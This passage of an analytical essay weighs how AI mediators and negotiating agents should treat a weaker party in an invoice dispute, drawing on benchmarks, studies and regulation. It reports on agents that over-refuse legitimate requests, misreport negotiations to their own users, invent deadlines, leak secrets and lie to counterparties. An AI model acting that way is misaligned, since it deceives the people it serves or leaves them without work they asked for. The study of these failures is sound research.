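OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions in a chain of command, from highest to lowest authority: OpenAI's fixed "root" rules, its system-level rules, instructions from developers (here called operators), instructions from users, and guidelines that context can override. The root rules are mostly prohibitions, including one on conduct that violates laws, which would cover the immigration threat wherever it amounts to extortion. Within those limits, whoever deploys and uses the model has authority over it. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI wants its models to follow this chain of command and not to pursue humanity's benefit on their own initiative. A model working for the company in the negotiation would therefore not be authorised to take the freelancer's side.

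OpenAI has since revised the document twice, in December 2025 and August 2026. The changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* mainly concern teenagers, false premises and the limits of a model's abilities, and none concerns negotiation or third parties.

Neither Anthropic's rules on principals nor OpenAI's chain of command provides for two users who are opponents, which is a mediator's normal situation. Under OpenAI's scheme, a later instruction replaces an earlier one with the same authority, which makes sense when one person changes their mind. But if both parties are in the same chat, the rule, read literally, lets whoever writes last control the summary. For example, if the freelancer asks for the summary to mention that nobody has produced the clause, the company can then have that sentence removed.

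An operator can fix this by instructing the model to act only on joint requests. It could also pass along both parties' messages as quoted text, which carries no authority under the *Model Spec*, so the parties would supply information without giving orders. Either way, the freelancer has to rely on the operator to write fair instructions. OpenAI gives developers wide latitude partly because it trusts that those who restrict users too much "will be less competitive in an open market". That trust is reasonable when users can switch products, but the freelancer did not choose the mediator on the company's website.

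### How loyal AI agents are in tests

Both developers acknowledge that their models do not always follow these documents. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested whether AI agents stay loyal to a principal while talking to someone with opposing interests. They distinguish six kinds of failure, which the table illustrates with an assistant working for the freelancer.

| Failure | What it could look like in the invoice dispute |
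|---|---|
| Leakage | The assistant tells the company that she would accept 3,500. |
| Capitulation | The company says its offer of 3,600 ends tonight, and the assistant accepts although she told it to hold out for 4,000. |
| Posture | The assistant remarks that she seems keen to get this settled. |
| Authoring | The assistant says nothing in the chat, but the letter it drafts mentions her minimum. |
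| Moderation | The assistant reveals which of the company's employees privately praised her work. |
| Sanity | She asks for a summary of her own notes, and the assistant refuses because they are confidential. |

The sixth category stops an agent from getting a perfect score by refusing everything. Each of the benchmark's 75 test cases combines a private briefing with a counterparty, played by another AI, who probes for secrets or applies pressure. Li and Shi ran 13 models on 36 of these cases, five times under each of three sets of instructions, and had other models judge whether the agent failed.

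Nine of the 13 models failed in at most 19.5% of runs. GLM-4.6 failed in 46%, GPT-5-mini in 54%, GPT-5 in 71% and Qwen3.5-27B in 75%. The three worst models mostly failed by leaving a legitimate request undone, which they did in 67% of runs, and they leaked something in only 3%. The nine better models left a legitimate request undone in 14% of runs and leaked something in 12%. On a new set of 24 cases, the better models leaked something in 18% of runs.

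A leak rate of that size matters in the hardship variant. If a leak about the rent turns an offer of 3,600 into one of 1,800, an 18% chance of a leak costs the freelancer 324 on average, which is more than the 100 she gains from the baseline settlement.

Li and Shi also wrote a prompt to make agents more loyal, which describes the counterparty as an adversarial stranger whose claims the agent cannot verify. In one set of runs, it cut Qwen3-32B's failure rate from 25% to 12%, but it did not help the models that already refused too much and often made them worse. Agents sometimes mistook their own principal for the stranger. They did so in 9 of 12 trials designed to provoke the mistake, and in 3 of 12 when each message was labelled with the reader's identity. A company's assistant with this prompt would presumably treat the freelancer's story about her rent as a tactic. That would protect the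 company against invented hardship, but it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's wish that Claude be considerate to the other side.

Loyalty as the benchmark measures it can also conflict with honesty. In one test case, reviewers suspect that a paper submitted to a conference is plagiarized. The committee head tells the agent to give the rejected author only the methodological criticisms, and the agent passes if it keeps the suspicion secret. Askell and colleagues count selective emphasis that creates a false impression as deception, at least towards users. An agent could therefore pass this test and still fall short of Anthropic's standard. Li and Shi's judges flagged fabrication and deception, but the paper gives no separate figures for them. It mentions that training meant to make one Claude model tougher in business dealings had contributed to dishonesty.

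The results come from a small set of cases with scripted AI opponents, and human opponents may be better at extracting secrets. Some of the models are also out of date, and OpenAI had retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT months before the paper appeared. The large differences between models are probably more informative than any one model's score. Bojie Li works at Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate bills by phone.

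### When the user is watching

An agent can also be too aggressive on its principal's behalf. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 simulated negotiations with eight models and seven bargaining games. In some runs, the agent had only a written description of its user's preferences. In others, it could consult a simulated user during the talks, and the user had to approve the final deal.

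Parties with a user present earned 13.7% more on average. But their agents presented the user's flexible preferences as fixed limits in 17.35% of runs, compared with 2.92% when no user was present. One user described a figure as a goal to aim for, "not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side that it was non-negotiable. This tactic was almost uncorrelated with the user's earnings (a typical correlation of 0.08).

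In the invoice dispute, false limits could prevent a deal both sides want. Suppose the freelancer hopes for 4,600 and the company hopes to pay 4,000, but each would move if pressed. If both assistants call these figures final, the talks fail and the parties go to court, although both figures lie inside the bargaining zone. If each assistant independently stated a false limit at the rate Pan and colleagues found, both would do so in about 3% of disputes, though some of those pairs of limits would still leave room for a deal.

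The agents also misled their own users. In 14.3% of runs with a user, the agent misreported the talks, claimed to have done something it had not, or invented a deadline. The rate ranged from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5. One agent told its user that the seller would not lower the price, although the seller had never said so. An assistant that did this to the freelancer could talk her into 3,600 as effectively as the company could. The agents misled the other side in 2.6% of runs, or 5.5% counting unfounded urgency and terms outside the game.

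It is unclear how much of this comes from having a user present. Agents without a user could read the preferences directly, while agents with one had to ask. The longer conversations also gave agents more chances to misbehave, although Pan and colleagues found that length explained only about a third of the increase in misconduct towards counterparties. Even when the user only ever replied "I'll leave it to you", agents misled them in 8.6% of runs. Real users might react differently from simulated ones, for example by noticing the false report.

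The study suggests that giving each party its own assistant may not be enough to protect them. The freelancer also needs a way to check what her assistant tells her, such as access to the full exchange with the company, which the simulated users did not have.

### Repeat players and who pays the mediator

A mediator whose role is clearly neutral can still have reasons to favour the company. In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the legal scholar Marc Galanter divided the parties to lawsuits into "one-shotters", who rarely go to court, and "repeat players", who are in court all the time. A repeat player writes the standard contract, knows which arguments tend to work and builds relationships with the people who run the system. It can accept losing one case if its approach works better over many. It can also settle the cases that might set a bad precedent and fight the ones it expects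 to win. Galanter thought these advantages would persist even with fair rules and honest judges.

AI could widen this gap. A company with thousands of invoices could run practice negotiations against the public model that most freelancers use and learn the lowest offer it tends to recommend accepting, while a freelancer with one invoice has no reason to do the same. But Galanter's preferred remedy was to organize one-shotters into groups that could act as repeat players. An assistant that serves many freelancers could partly fill the role of such a group by using what it learns about a company's past settlements, if its operator and users allow it.

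The mediator's fees also give the company an advantage. Suppose a platform charges 300 per dispute and the company brings it 1,000 disputes a year, worth 300,000 in fees. A freelancer who feels badly treated probably wouldn't have come back anyway. The platform can end up favouring the company without anyone ordering it to, just by keeping the version of its software that its best customer likes. If that version lowers the average settlement by 50, the company saves 50,000 a year.

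The best evidence that this happens concerns arbitrators. In *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration* (2011), Alexander Colvin found that American employees won less often, and received less, when the arbitrator had handled more than one case with the same employer. This may be because arbitrators favour employers who can hire them again, but larger employers may also choose arbitrators more skilfully or settle their weak cases early. In 2009 Minnesota's attorney general sued the National Arbitration Forum, which handled large numbers of consumer debt cases, alleging that it had hidden its financial ties to the debt-collection industry. The Forum agreed within days to stop taking new consumer cases. A mediator has less power than an arbitrator because the parties can refuse to settle, but the deceived or desperate freelancer may not feel able to refuse.

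Splitting the fee equally could leave her worse off than suing, because her share would be 150 and she gains only 100 by settling for 3,600. It would be better for the company to pay into a common fund, or for a freelance marketplace to charge every client a small levy, as long as the payer cannot choose the mediator or reward it for low settlements. The operator could also publish average settlements for each company that uses the mediator often, so outsiders can look for a pattern.

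### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act classifies some AI used in mediation as high-risk. The category covers AI that helps a court research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case, and AI that does similar work in alternative dispute resolution, which includes mediation and arbitration. The Act's preamble limits the second group to proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties. An AI mediator that estimates how a court would rule on the invoice probably qualifies, because a signed settlement is binding. One that only schedules meetings or tidies up drafts probably does not, because the Act exempts narrow procedural and preparatory tasks. The company's own negotiation assistant also seems to fall outside the category.

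Whoever develops a high-risk system must manage its risks, examine its training data for bias, document how it works, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. An organization that uses the system must assign competent people to oversee it, and must tell people when it is making or assisting with decisions about them. These duties were originally due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses of this kind, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

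These duties could help uncover a mediator's bias, because logs let people compare settlements across thousands of cases. But the company can still pay for the mediator, and the duties do not determine what the mediator should do about an offer of 1,800.

Since February 2025, a separate ban that also covers negotiation assistants has prohibited AI that exploits a vulnerability arising from a person's age, disability or particular social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the AI also materially distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Being unable to pay the rent might count as such a vulnerability. But the freelancer accepts 1,800 because it is better than waiting for a trial, so it would be hard to show that the offer itself distorted her behaviour or harmed her. The case would be stronger against an AI that invented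 a deadline because it knew she couldn't pay her rent.

### A party with nobody on its side

Fried's defence of partisans is most convincing when each side has one. If the company has an assistant and the freelancer has nobody, the company's assistant can stay above the floor and still leave her much worse off. Suppose again that she has misread her contract and puts her chance of winning at 10%. The assistant offers 500 and she accepts. Nobody has lied to or threatened her, but she has lost 3,000 compared with suing, as in the deception variant. A mediator protecting the process would have corrected her mistake, but a company's assistant following a strict role-based rule would stay silent.

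One reply is that she should have her own assistant. This used to be impractical for small claims, because a lawyer could cost more than the settlement would gain her, but an AI assistant may cost almost nothing. It would tell her that her real fallback is 3,500. However, an assistant helps only people who know they need one, and the company can afford a better one. A mediation platform could offer every unrepresented party an assistant before the talks begin, separate from the mediator and with its own confidential records. If the company pays for that assistant as well, the funding problem returns.

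Another reply is to raise the minimum that the AI owes the other side when that side has no adviser. American lawyers already work under a modest version of this. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.3, a lawyer dealing with someone who has no lawyer may not pretend to be disinterested, and must try to correct any misunderstanding about whom the lawyer represents. If the two sides' interests conflict, the only legal advice the lawyer may give that person is to find a lawyer. An AI working for the company could follow the same rule by telling the freelancer, "I represent the company, so please have someone else check the contract before you sign."

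Such a warning may not be enough. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of a jar of coins with an adviser's help. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When these advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to compensate. The freelancer might likewise read that the AI works for the company and still trust what it tells her about her claim.

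A higher floor could require the assistant to correct an obvious and serious mistake, or at least to refuse to close a deal that depends on one. This would be a heavy burden on the company, which could lose 3,100 by the correction. A company that can choose between two assistants will prefer the one without this rule, so a developer who adopts it alone may lose the customer and protect nobody. The rule would work better if the law or an agreement among developers applied it to all of them. Companies would also benefit, since their own suppliers' mistakes would no longer count against them when a larger firm's AI was on the other side.

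Some defenders of role-based duties would keep the AI's minimum duties as they are. The company's assistant serves the company, they could say, and courts, legal aid and regulators exist to protect people like the freelancer. This division of labour makes an AI's conduct predictable and spares the company from paying for an agent that works against it. But courts and regulators usually act on complaints, and a freelancer who believes she had no claim will not complain. An assistant that follows its role strictly would also press every advantage, while the human negotiators it replaces sometimes hold back out of pity or embarrassment.

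Even a modest duty to correct mistakes requires the assistant to recognize them. The freelancer may accept 500 because she has misread her contract, or because she knows that her work was poor and wants the matter closed. From the company's side of the conversation, the assistant may be unable to tell which.

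## Can an AI tell exploitation from a hard bargain?

A mediator hears both sides, so it has more information than the company's assistant, but it can face the same difficulty because exploitation and a hard bargain can produce identical conversations, word for word. Suppose the company offers 1,800 and refuses to go higher, and the freelancer accepts. In the hardship variant, she has a 70% chance of winning in court and takes the money because her rent is due. On Wertheimer's market test, the company is exploiting her. Suppose instead that her work was poor, both sides put her chance of winning at 40%, and she is in no hurry. Suing is then worth 1,700 to her (40% of 6,000, minus 700) and would cost the company 3,400. At 1,800 she gains 100 and the company gains 1,600, exactly as in the baseline hard bargain.

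Strict neutrality is the only one of the four positions that lets the AI ignore the difference between exploitation and a hard bargain. Protecting the process is easier than helping the weaker party, because what people write often contains evidence of lies and threats but may not show that one party is weaker.

### What a transcript shows

Four warning signs can appear in the text of a negotiation. Each also has an innocent explanation.

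| Sign | Example | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | The company cites a clause that is not in the contract. | It has mixed up two contracts. |
| Threat | The company brings up her immigration status while discussing the price. | It needs her work status for its payment records. |
| False urgency | "This offer ends tonight." | The manager's budget really does expire. |
| One-sided concessions | She comes down from 6,000 to 1,900 while the company goes up from 1,700 to 1,800. | Her first demand was unrealistic. |

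An AI can check some of these signs more easily than others. It can settle the first by reading the contract. It can ask the company why it set a deadline, or see whether the offer is still open the next morning. Concessions are the least reliable sign, because they depend on where each side started. If a claimant with a 6,000 invoice opens at 12,000, the company opens at 4,000, and they settle at 5,000, she has conceded 7,000 to the company's 1,000, yet she has done very well.

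An AI can check especially little when the parties are negotiating only a price. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had 13 models bargain in scenarios from business-school courses and used another model to count their false statements. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made about 23 false statements per 100 messages when the talks covered several issues, and about 50 when they covered only a price. The researchers suggest that negotiators with only a price to discuss rely on stories about costs, urgency and rival quotes, which the other side cannot verify. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to get a slightly larger share of the surplus. But the count includes bluffs about a party's own limit, so much of this lying may be ordinary hard bargaining.

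Some facts never reach the transcript. An AI can estimate the legal part of the freelancer's fallback from the contract and the work she delivered, but it cannot see her bank balance. A good adviser will tell her to hide her need for cash, so the people in hardship who have the best advice may be the hardest to spot. The AI would also miss pressure applied outside the conversation, for example if the manager made the immigration threat by phone.

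### Satisfied parties can still have lost

An operator can't reliably detect exploitation by asking the parties afterwards whether they were happy with the deal, because people judge a deal against what they think they would have had without it. The deceived freelancer believes her claim is worthless, so a settlement of 500 looks like a gain of 500. In the baseline case, she knows her fallback and sees that a settlement of 3,600 gains her only 100. She could easily be more satisfied with the fraud, which cost her 3,000, than with the honest hard bargain.

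Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) suggests that people also fail to notice when a weak negotiator costs them money. In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees, gave each a budget of $100, and had Claude models buy and sell their belongings for them. The models interviewed each person about what they wanted, then haggled on the company's Slack without consulting them again. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, Claude Opus 4.5, then its frontier model, represented everyone. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

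For the same item, Opus earned sellers 2.68 dollars more than Haiku did, and it saved buyers 2.45 dollars. These differences are large given the median price of 12 dollars. The same buyer paid 65 dollars for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and 38 dollars when Haiku was. Yet participants gave the two models' deals nearly identical fairness ratings. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair and each end meant unfair to one side, deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06.

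Participants did not reliably prefer the better results even when they could compare them. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other. After seeing what their agents had bought and sold, 17 ranked the Opus results higher and 11 ranked the Haiku results higher, a split that could easily be due to chance.

The fairness scale has a weakness, since complaints in opposite directions would cancel out and leave an average of 4. The participants were also colleagues trading small items with their employer's money, and nobody was exploiting anyone, so the experiment shows how people react to a gap in skill but provides little evidence about fraud or threats. Still, it undermines the idea that a party who has done badly will complain.

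The losses can be larger. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain in buyer-seller pairs over real cars, electronics and homes. The baseline was sales between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators in the group. When GPT-3.5 replaced the seller, it received 14.13% less, and two small Qwen models received about 7% less. Weak buyers lost less, paying 1% to 2% more than the baseline. The weak models were already old at the time, and no real customers took part, so the exact percentages matter less than the direction.

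A 14% loss would reduce an even settlement of 4,350 in the invoice dispute to about 3,735. That is still inside the bargaining zone, and a mediator reading the transcript would probably see ordinary haggling. Some losses in the study were easier to spot. Buyer agents with generous budgets sometimes revealed their budget when the seller asked and then paid more than the list price, which a mediator that knew the list price could catch.

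### Judging who can hold out longer

To recognize a power asymmetry, an AI has to work out how good each side's fallback is and how urgently each side needs a deal. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models respond to such differences when told about them. The same model played both a buyer and a seller negotiating over a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000, and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. In six scenarios, the researchers made one or both sides strong or weak by changing their fallbacks and time pressure.

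The models mostly did not adjust to these differences. Weak sellers still opened with extreme demands, and some strong buyers conceded more than weak ones did. When GPT-4.1-mini had no description of the house, its median price was 225,000 in all six scenarios. In an earlier study of the same sale without the added power differences, human pairs typically settled in the middle, at 230,000. Shah and colleagues tested only four small OpenAI models, too narrow a range to support their conclusion that better models do not negotiate better.

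A model may also understand who has the upper hand but fail to act on that understanding. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, separated these two abilities. Their agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, such as price, delivery and warranty. In some runs, one agent received a ranked list of what the other side cared about. The researchers then compared the agent's written reasoning with its offers.

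The agents understood the list. By the middle of the talks, more than 70% of what informed buyers had written about the seller's priorities was correct. Even agents without the list guessed better than chance. But the information did not reliably help the side that had it. When only the seller knew the buyer's priorities, the buyer's average score rose by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the seller's fell by 0.044. Sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted without asking for much in return, and the final price followed the first price mentioned more closely than it followed either side's preferences.

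*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) similarly notes that current models often fail to exploit an opponent's reservation value even when they know it. If so, a leak about the freelancer's rent might hurt her less against an AI than against a shrewd manager. She should not count on this, because companies have good reason to want agents that press an advantage.

The findings are mildly encouraging for a mediator, who only has to recognize leverage, not use it. However, the agents in the car study learned about preferences from a list. Inferring a hidden fallback from conversation is harder, and *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) found little sign that models get better at it as the talks go on. In that study, 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, negotiated with a simulated opponent while estimating its secret reservation value, urgency and bargaining stance. Over ten rounds,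 every leading model's combined error on the three estimates stayed flat or grew.

All 13 models earned less on average in versions where the opponent's wording gave honest clues to its stance than in versions where the wording was uninformative, although for four of them the difference could have been chance. The researchers say friendly wording led the models to concede too much. A mediator that reacted to tone in the same way could mistake a polite company for a reasonable one.

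None of these studies tested a mediator, which can question both sides in private and ask for documents. It would probably do better than a bargainer who has to guess, but it would still depend on what the parties chose to tell it.

### Detecting lies and manipulation

Models are poor at spotting lies from wording alone. Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, gave four models 700 statements from earlier research, including hotel reviews, court testimony and interviews with students who denied cheating. About half were lies. The models judged each statement several times, with instructions based on seven theories of how people lie. Of the 39,200 judgments, 54.6% were correct, which is about as accurate as people usually are and not much better than a coin toss.

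The instructions strongly affected how suspicious the models were. The models called 88.1% of statements true when given a theory that people are mostly honest, but only 32.2% when given a theory that liars avoid details anyone could check. Average accuracy varied much less across the seven theories, from 50.9% to 58.8%. An operator who tells a mediator to watch carefully for lies may therefore get more accusations with little or no gain in accuracy.

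An AI can judge a message better when it can compare it with something outside the message. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied Diplomacy, a board game whose players make private promises and then all move at once. In games where players had labelled their own lies, about 5% of messages were lies. The researchers tested two kinds of detector on 1,000 messages, 80 of them lies. A small Llama model, given the message and the state of the game, flagged 45.5% of the lies, but only 9.5% of the messages it flagged were lies. Flagging messages at random would have been right 8% of the time.

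The other detector translated each proposal into moves on the board, then used Cicero, an AI that plays Diplomacy at a human level, to estimate three quantities: what the recipient would gain if the sender kept the promise, what the recipient would lose if the sender broke it, and what the sender would gain from the deception. A classifier combined these estimates with the wording of the message. It flagged 20 messages, 19 of which were lies, but missed 61 other lies, mostly because they contained no concrete proposal to evaluate. On a second set of games, human reviewers agreed with 72.7% of its flags.

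An AI mediator could reason similarly about the clause in the freelancer's contract. If the company's claim is true, she gains 500 by settling. If it is false, she loses 3,000 compared with suing, and the company gains 4,700. The claim is worth checking, even if the manager sounds honest, because so much depends on it.

Models disagree about what counts as a lie even when they have full access to the facts. For *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues gave eight models the transcripts and both sides' private instructions, which a real mediator would rarely have. The models' agreement on how often each side lied was 0.33, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5 came closest to the average of two human annotators, with a correlation of 0.755, but three of the eight models scored below 0.25. The two annotators' own counts had a correlation of only 0.64, so some of the disagreement comes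 from the task itself.

Manipulation is broader than lying, since people can also manipulate someone with true statements, for instance by making them feel guilty. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) reported that leading models struggled to detect manipulation in conversations among several people, although a two-stage prompt improved the results. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) found that better training objectives could bring small models' performance close to that of large ones. It also recommended using such detectors to support human decisions rather than relying on them alone.

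Newer models will probably interpret conversations better than most of the models in these tests, but they still cannot work out a fact that nobody has mentioned, such as whether the manager has really received a rival quote.

### When an alarm justifies acting

Suppose an AI mediator handles 10,000 disputes, of which 500 (5%) involve exploitation. Suppose it catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, which is much better than the evidence on wording alone would support. It would correctly flag 400 disputes, miss 100 cases of exploitation, and wrongly flag 950 honest disputes. Only about 30% of its 1,350 flags would be correct, because honest disputes are so much more common.

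A detector that was right 54.6% of the time about both honest and exploitative disputes would do far worse, because its alarm would raise the probability of exploitation only from 5% to about 6%.

Whether 30% is enough depends on what the AI does next. Let p be the probability that the alarm is right, B the benefit of acting if it is, and C the cost of acting if it is not. Acting is worthwhile on average when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C. Rearranging gives the threshold:

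p > C / (B + C)

Suppose B is 1,000. If the AI asks an honest company to point to the clause, the company loses a minute or two and may be slightly offended. If that harm is 20, the threshold is 20/1,020, or about 2%. Withdrawing from an honest negotiation does much more harm, since the two sides may end up in court and lose most of the 1,700 they would have saved by settling. If that harm is 1,500, the threshold is 1,500/2,500, or 60%.

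At 30%, the AI should therefore ask the question rather than withdraw. Doing either after all 1,350 alarms brings a benefit of 400,000, but asking costs 19,000 and withdrawing costs 1,425,000. An alarm alone would justify withdrawal only if the detector flagged fewer than 3% of honest disputes.

The company's answer can make the mediator more certain. Suppose the company fails to produce the clause in 90% of the disputes where the alarm was right and 10% of those where it was wrong. Those failures would include 360 exploitative disputes and 95 honest ones, so the probability of exploitation rises to 79% when the company can't produce the clause. Stronger moves, such as declining to draft the terms, are then easier to justify.

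If asking the question costs less than about 12, it is worth asking even in the 8,650 disputes that raised no alarm, because about 1.2% of them still involve exploitation. The mediator then doesn't need a detector to decide when to ask, which is another reason to ask every party at the start to document any clause they rely on.

These results depend heavily on the 5% figure, and nobody knows the true figure for mediation. If only 1% of disputes involved exploitation, 7% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. If 20% did, 67% would be correct, which is enough to justify withdrawal. An operator could estimate the rate by having people investigate a random sample of cases, but the investigators would need to look beyond the transcripts.

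The calculation also assumes that B is the same for every move, which is often false. In the deception variant, a question that exposes the lie could gain the freelancer about 3,100, while withdrawal may leave her still believing it. In the hardship variant, withdrawal costs her the 300 she would gain from the deal, even if she is being exploited. B is then negative, so withdrawing is a bad idea even when the exploitation is certain.

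### Feigned weakness

If the AI helps whoever seems weaker, people will have a reason to seem weak. Suppose it responds to a plea of hardship by pressing the company to pay 4,350 instead of 3,600. Saying that the rent is due is then worth 750 to any freelancer, whether or not it is true. If 10 freelancers in 100 are desperate and say so, and half of the other 90 learn to say the same, 55 will plead hardship and only 18% of them will be telling the truth. The company can also feign weakness, for example by claiming that it is close to insolvency.

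One participant in Project Deal asked for an agent that talked like "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck". The agent lamented its poverty while haggling over a folding bike, although it had advertised a budget of 100 dollars. The seller suggested 75 dollars, and the agent got the bike for 65. The other participants could presumably tell that the poverty was a joke, but a detector that searched messages for signs of hardship might have ranked this agent as the party most likely to be exploited.

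The AI could ask for proof, such as an eviction notice. That would deter some false pleas but humiliate people who are telling the truth, and many kinds of need leave no documents. The AI could also ask the freelancer to choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later, such as 1,800 this week or 3,600 in two months. A freelancer who is only pretending to be desperate will take the larger sum. The test works only if the company has agreed to honour both offers, because a hypothetical question is easy to answer falsely. But a company could use the same offers to find out which freelancers are desperate and pay them less.

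A mediator that protects only the process is harder to fool. Someone who falsely accuses the company of inventing a clause gains little, because the AI will look at the contract. False reports of private threats are a more serious problem, since the AI usually cannot check them. It can still pause the talks and involve a human without deciding who is telling the truth, though a party who wanted a delay could abuse that too.

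### Dialect, culture and manner

Detectors can also misclassify what someone is doing because of how they write. They may flag a blunt message from a person writing in a second language as a threat, or classify a frightened person's polite "as you think best" as free agreement. The mediators' warning that abusers may seem calm and victims hostile applies to text too.

There is already evidence that AI systems treat people differently because of such cues. *Pressing Questions for the Use of AI in ADR* (alternative dispute resolution), by Sullivan, Shack and Henry, cites research in which chatbots made covertly racist decisions based on a user's dialect. In another example, a chatbot suggested a salary of $79,375 for a lawyer with a name like Tamika and $82,485 for one with a name like Todd. The paper also mentions COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, which wrongly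 labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. None of these systems was meant to detect exploitation in a negotiation, but a detector trained on similar data could easily pick up similar biases. *SELF-PERCEPT* left other dialects and languages for later research.

Suppose the detector wrongly flags 10% of honest disputes, but 20% when one party writes in a dialect it handles badly. If exploitation is equally common in those disputes and the detector still catches 80% of it, an alarm in one of them is right only 17% of the time. A freelancer who writes in that dialect would face twice as many unfounded interruptions. If the AI withdrew after each alarm, she would lose twice as many good settlements, and companies might become reluctant to hire people who write in it.

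The detector could also miss more exploitation in that group. Adjusting the overall alarm rate would not fix this, because fewer false alarms for one group could mean more missed cases for another. It is safer for the AI to base its stronger moves on facts that do not depend on style, such as whether the clause exists, and to use tone at most as a reason to ask a question.

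## What AI mediators have done for the parties in experiments

An AI mediator can help people without recognizing exploitation, for example by finding terms that both sides prefer. In experiments with several hundred people, AI mediators often left the parties more satisfied or calmer. But one party can lose even when the average result is good, and hardly any of the experiments gave one side the kind of advantage that the company has over the freelancer.

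In a 2024 study, Tan and co-authors gave language models written disputes, and raters judged the models' choice of intervention as good as or better than that of human annotators. The same year, Tessler and co-authors built the Habermas Machine, which drafts statements that a divided group can endorse, and people preferred its drafts to a human mediator's. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), the machine at first weighted minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, then gave them extra weight after participants had criticized its drafts. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) notes that minorities had this influence only on average, so no particular minority can count on it. The minorities in these experiments were outnumbered, but nobody owed them money or could threaten them.

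### Improving a deal after both sides have agreed

In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026), 344 people in the United States negotiated the sale of a web domain in pairs. The seller was a geography teacher who had bought the domain by mistake, and the buyer owned a small business. In one group, whatever the pair agreed by text chat was final. In the other, after the pair had agreed, an AI based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 interviewed each person in confidence for three minutes and drafted a revised agreement, which replaced the first one only if both accepted it. The negotiation theorist Howard Raiffa proposed this procedure in 1985 and called it a post-settlement settlement.

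Both people accepted the AI's proposal in 65 of 75 pairs, or 87%. In nine pairs only one person accepted, and in one pair neither did. People in the AI group rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.90 in the other group. They also rated the agreement as fairer to both sides (5.55 compared with 4.84).

Older software for the same purpose did much worse. In a 2016 study of a system called Inspire, 163 pairs reached a deal that could have been better for both, and only 21 of those pairs improved it. Inspire relied on preferences people had stated before the negotiation, and the pairs had to reopen talks to change anything. After people have agreed, the newer AI asks them what they want and writes the new deal itself.

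Most of the changes were practical. Only 12 of the 75 first agreements contained anything besides a price, while every AI proposal did. The new terms usually covered when and how the buyer would pay and who would handle the transfer.

The group without the AI had no interview in this experiment, so some of the extra satisfaction may come from the attention or from hearing that an offer is "win-win". The experiment also did not score the agreements against what each person had reason to want. Acceptance is therefore the main evidence that both sides gained, but someone who misunderstands their own position can accept a change that hurts them.

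### Why people reveal more once they have a deal

Before the parties agree on a price, each could use the other's private information to get a better one. A buyer who needs the domain for a product launch next week will hide the deadline, because the seller could hold out for more money. Once the price is fixed, the seller can't use the deadline that way, because the first deal stands unless both sides replace it. The buyer can now mention the launch, and the seller can admit to wanting a quick sale too, and at worst neither gains anything by it.

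Yang and Nyarko cite a 2020 experiment by Onderstal and Yang that supports this reasoning. Suppliers competing for a contract knew which project location the buyer valued most. When this was also the cheapest location for suppliers, revealing the buyer's preference before the auction would have led them to bid the price down. Suppliers recommended that location in 42% of cases when asked before the auction, and winning suppliers recommended it in 94% of cases afterwards.

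The reasoning has exceptions. One could see the second stage as another negotiation with the first deal as each side's fallback, and some evidence suggests that better fallbacks make people less forthcoming. The parties may also have reason to keep secrets if they will negotiate again. If a freelancer tells the AI after signing that her rent was overdue, and the AI passes this on, the company has a reason to offer her less next time. Even if the AI keeps it confidential, the company may guess that she needs money when the AI proposes paying her a month earlier.

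After a deal is signed, the parties can safely reveal a deadline or a preference, but they still have reason to hide some facts, most importantly any lies they told. The company that invented a contract clause has good reason to keep quiet after the freelancer signs, because she could ask a court to set the settlement aside if she found out. A mediator who arrives after the deal can therefore expect the parties to be more candid about everything except the facts that would undo it.

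### How both sides can gain from a lopsided bargain

The AI left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 pairs and proposed a lower one in the other two. But when Yang and Nyarko used a model to classify the 152 interviews, it found 13 in which the person wanted to adjust the upfront price.

Suppose the freelancer has settled for 3,600, as in the baseline invoice dispute, and the company would normally pay in 60 days. An AI interviews both sides and learns that payment this week would be worth 80 to her and cost the company 20. It also learns that the source files for her work would be worth 150 to the company and would take her time worth 30 to prepare. It proposes adding both changes to the deal and keeping the price at 3,600.

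| Agreement | Her gain over suing | Company's gain over a trial |
|---|---|---|
| First deal at 3,600 | 100 | 1,600 |
| Same price with the new terms | 150 | 1,730 |
| New terms and a price of 3,730 | 280 | 1,600 |

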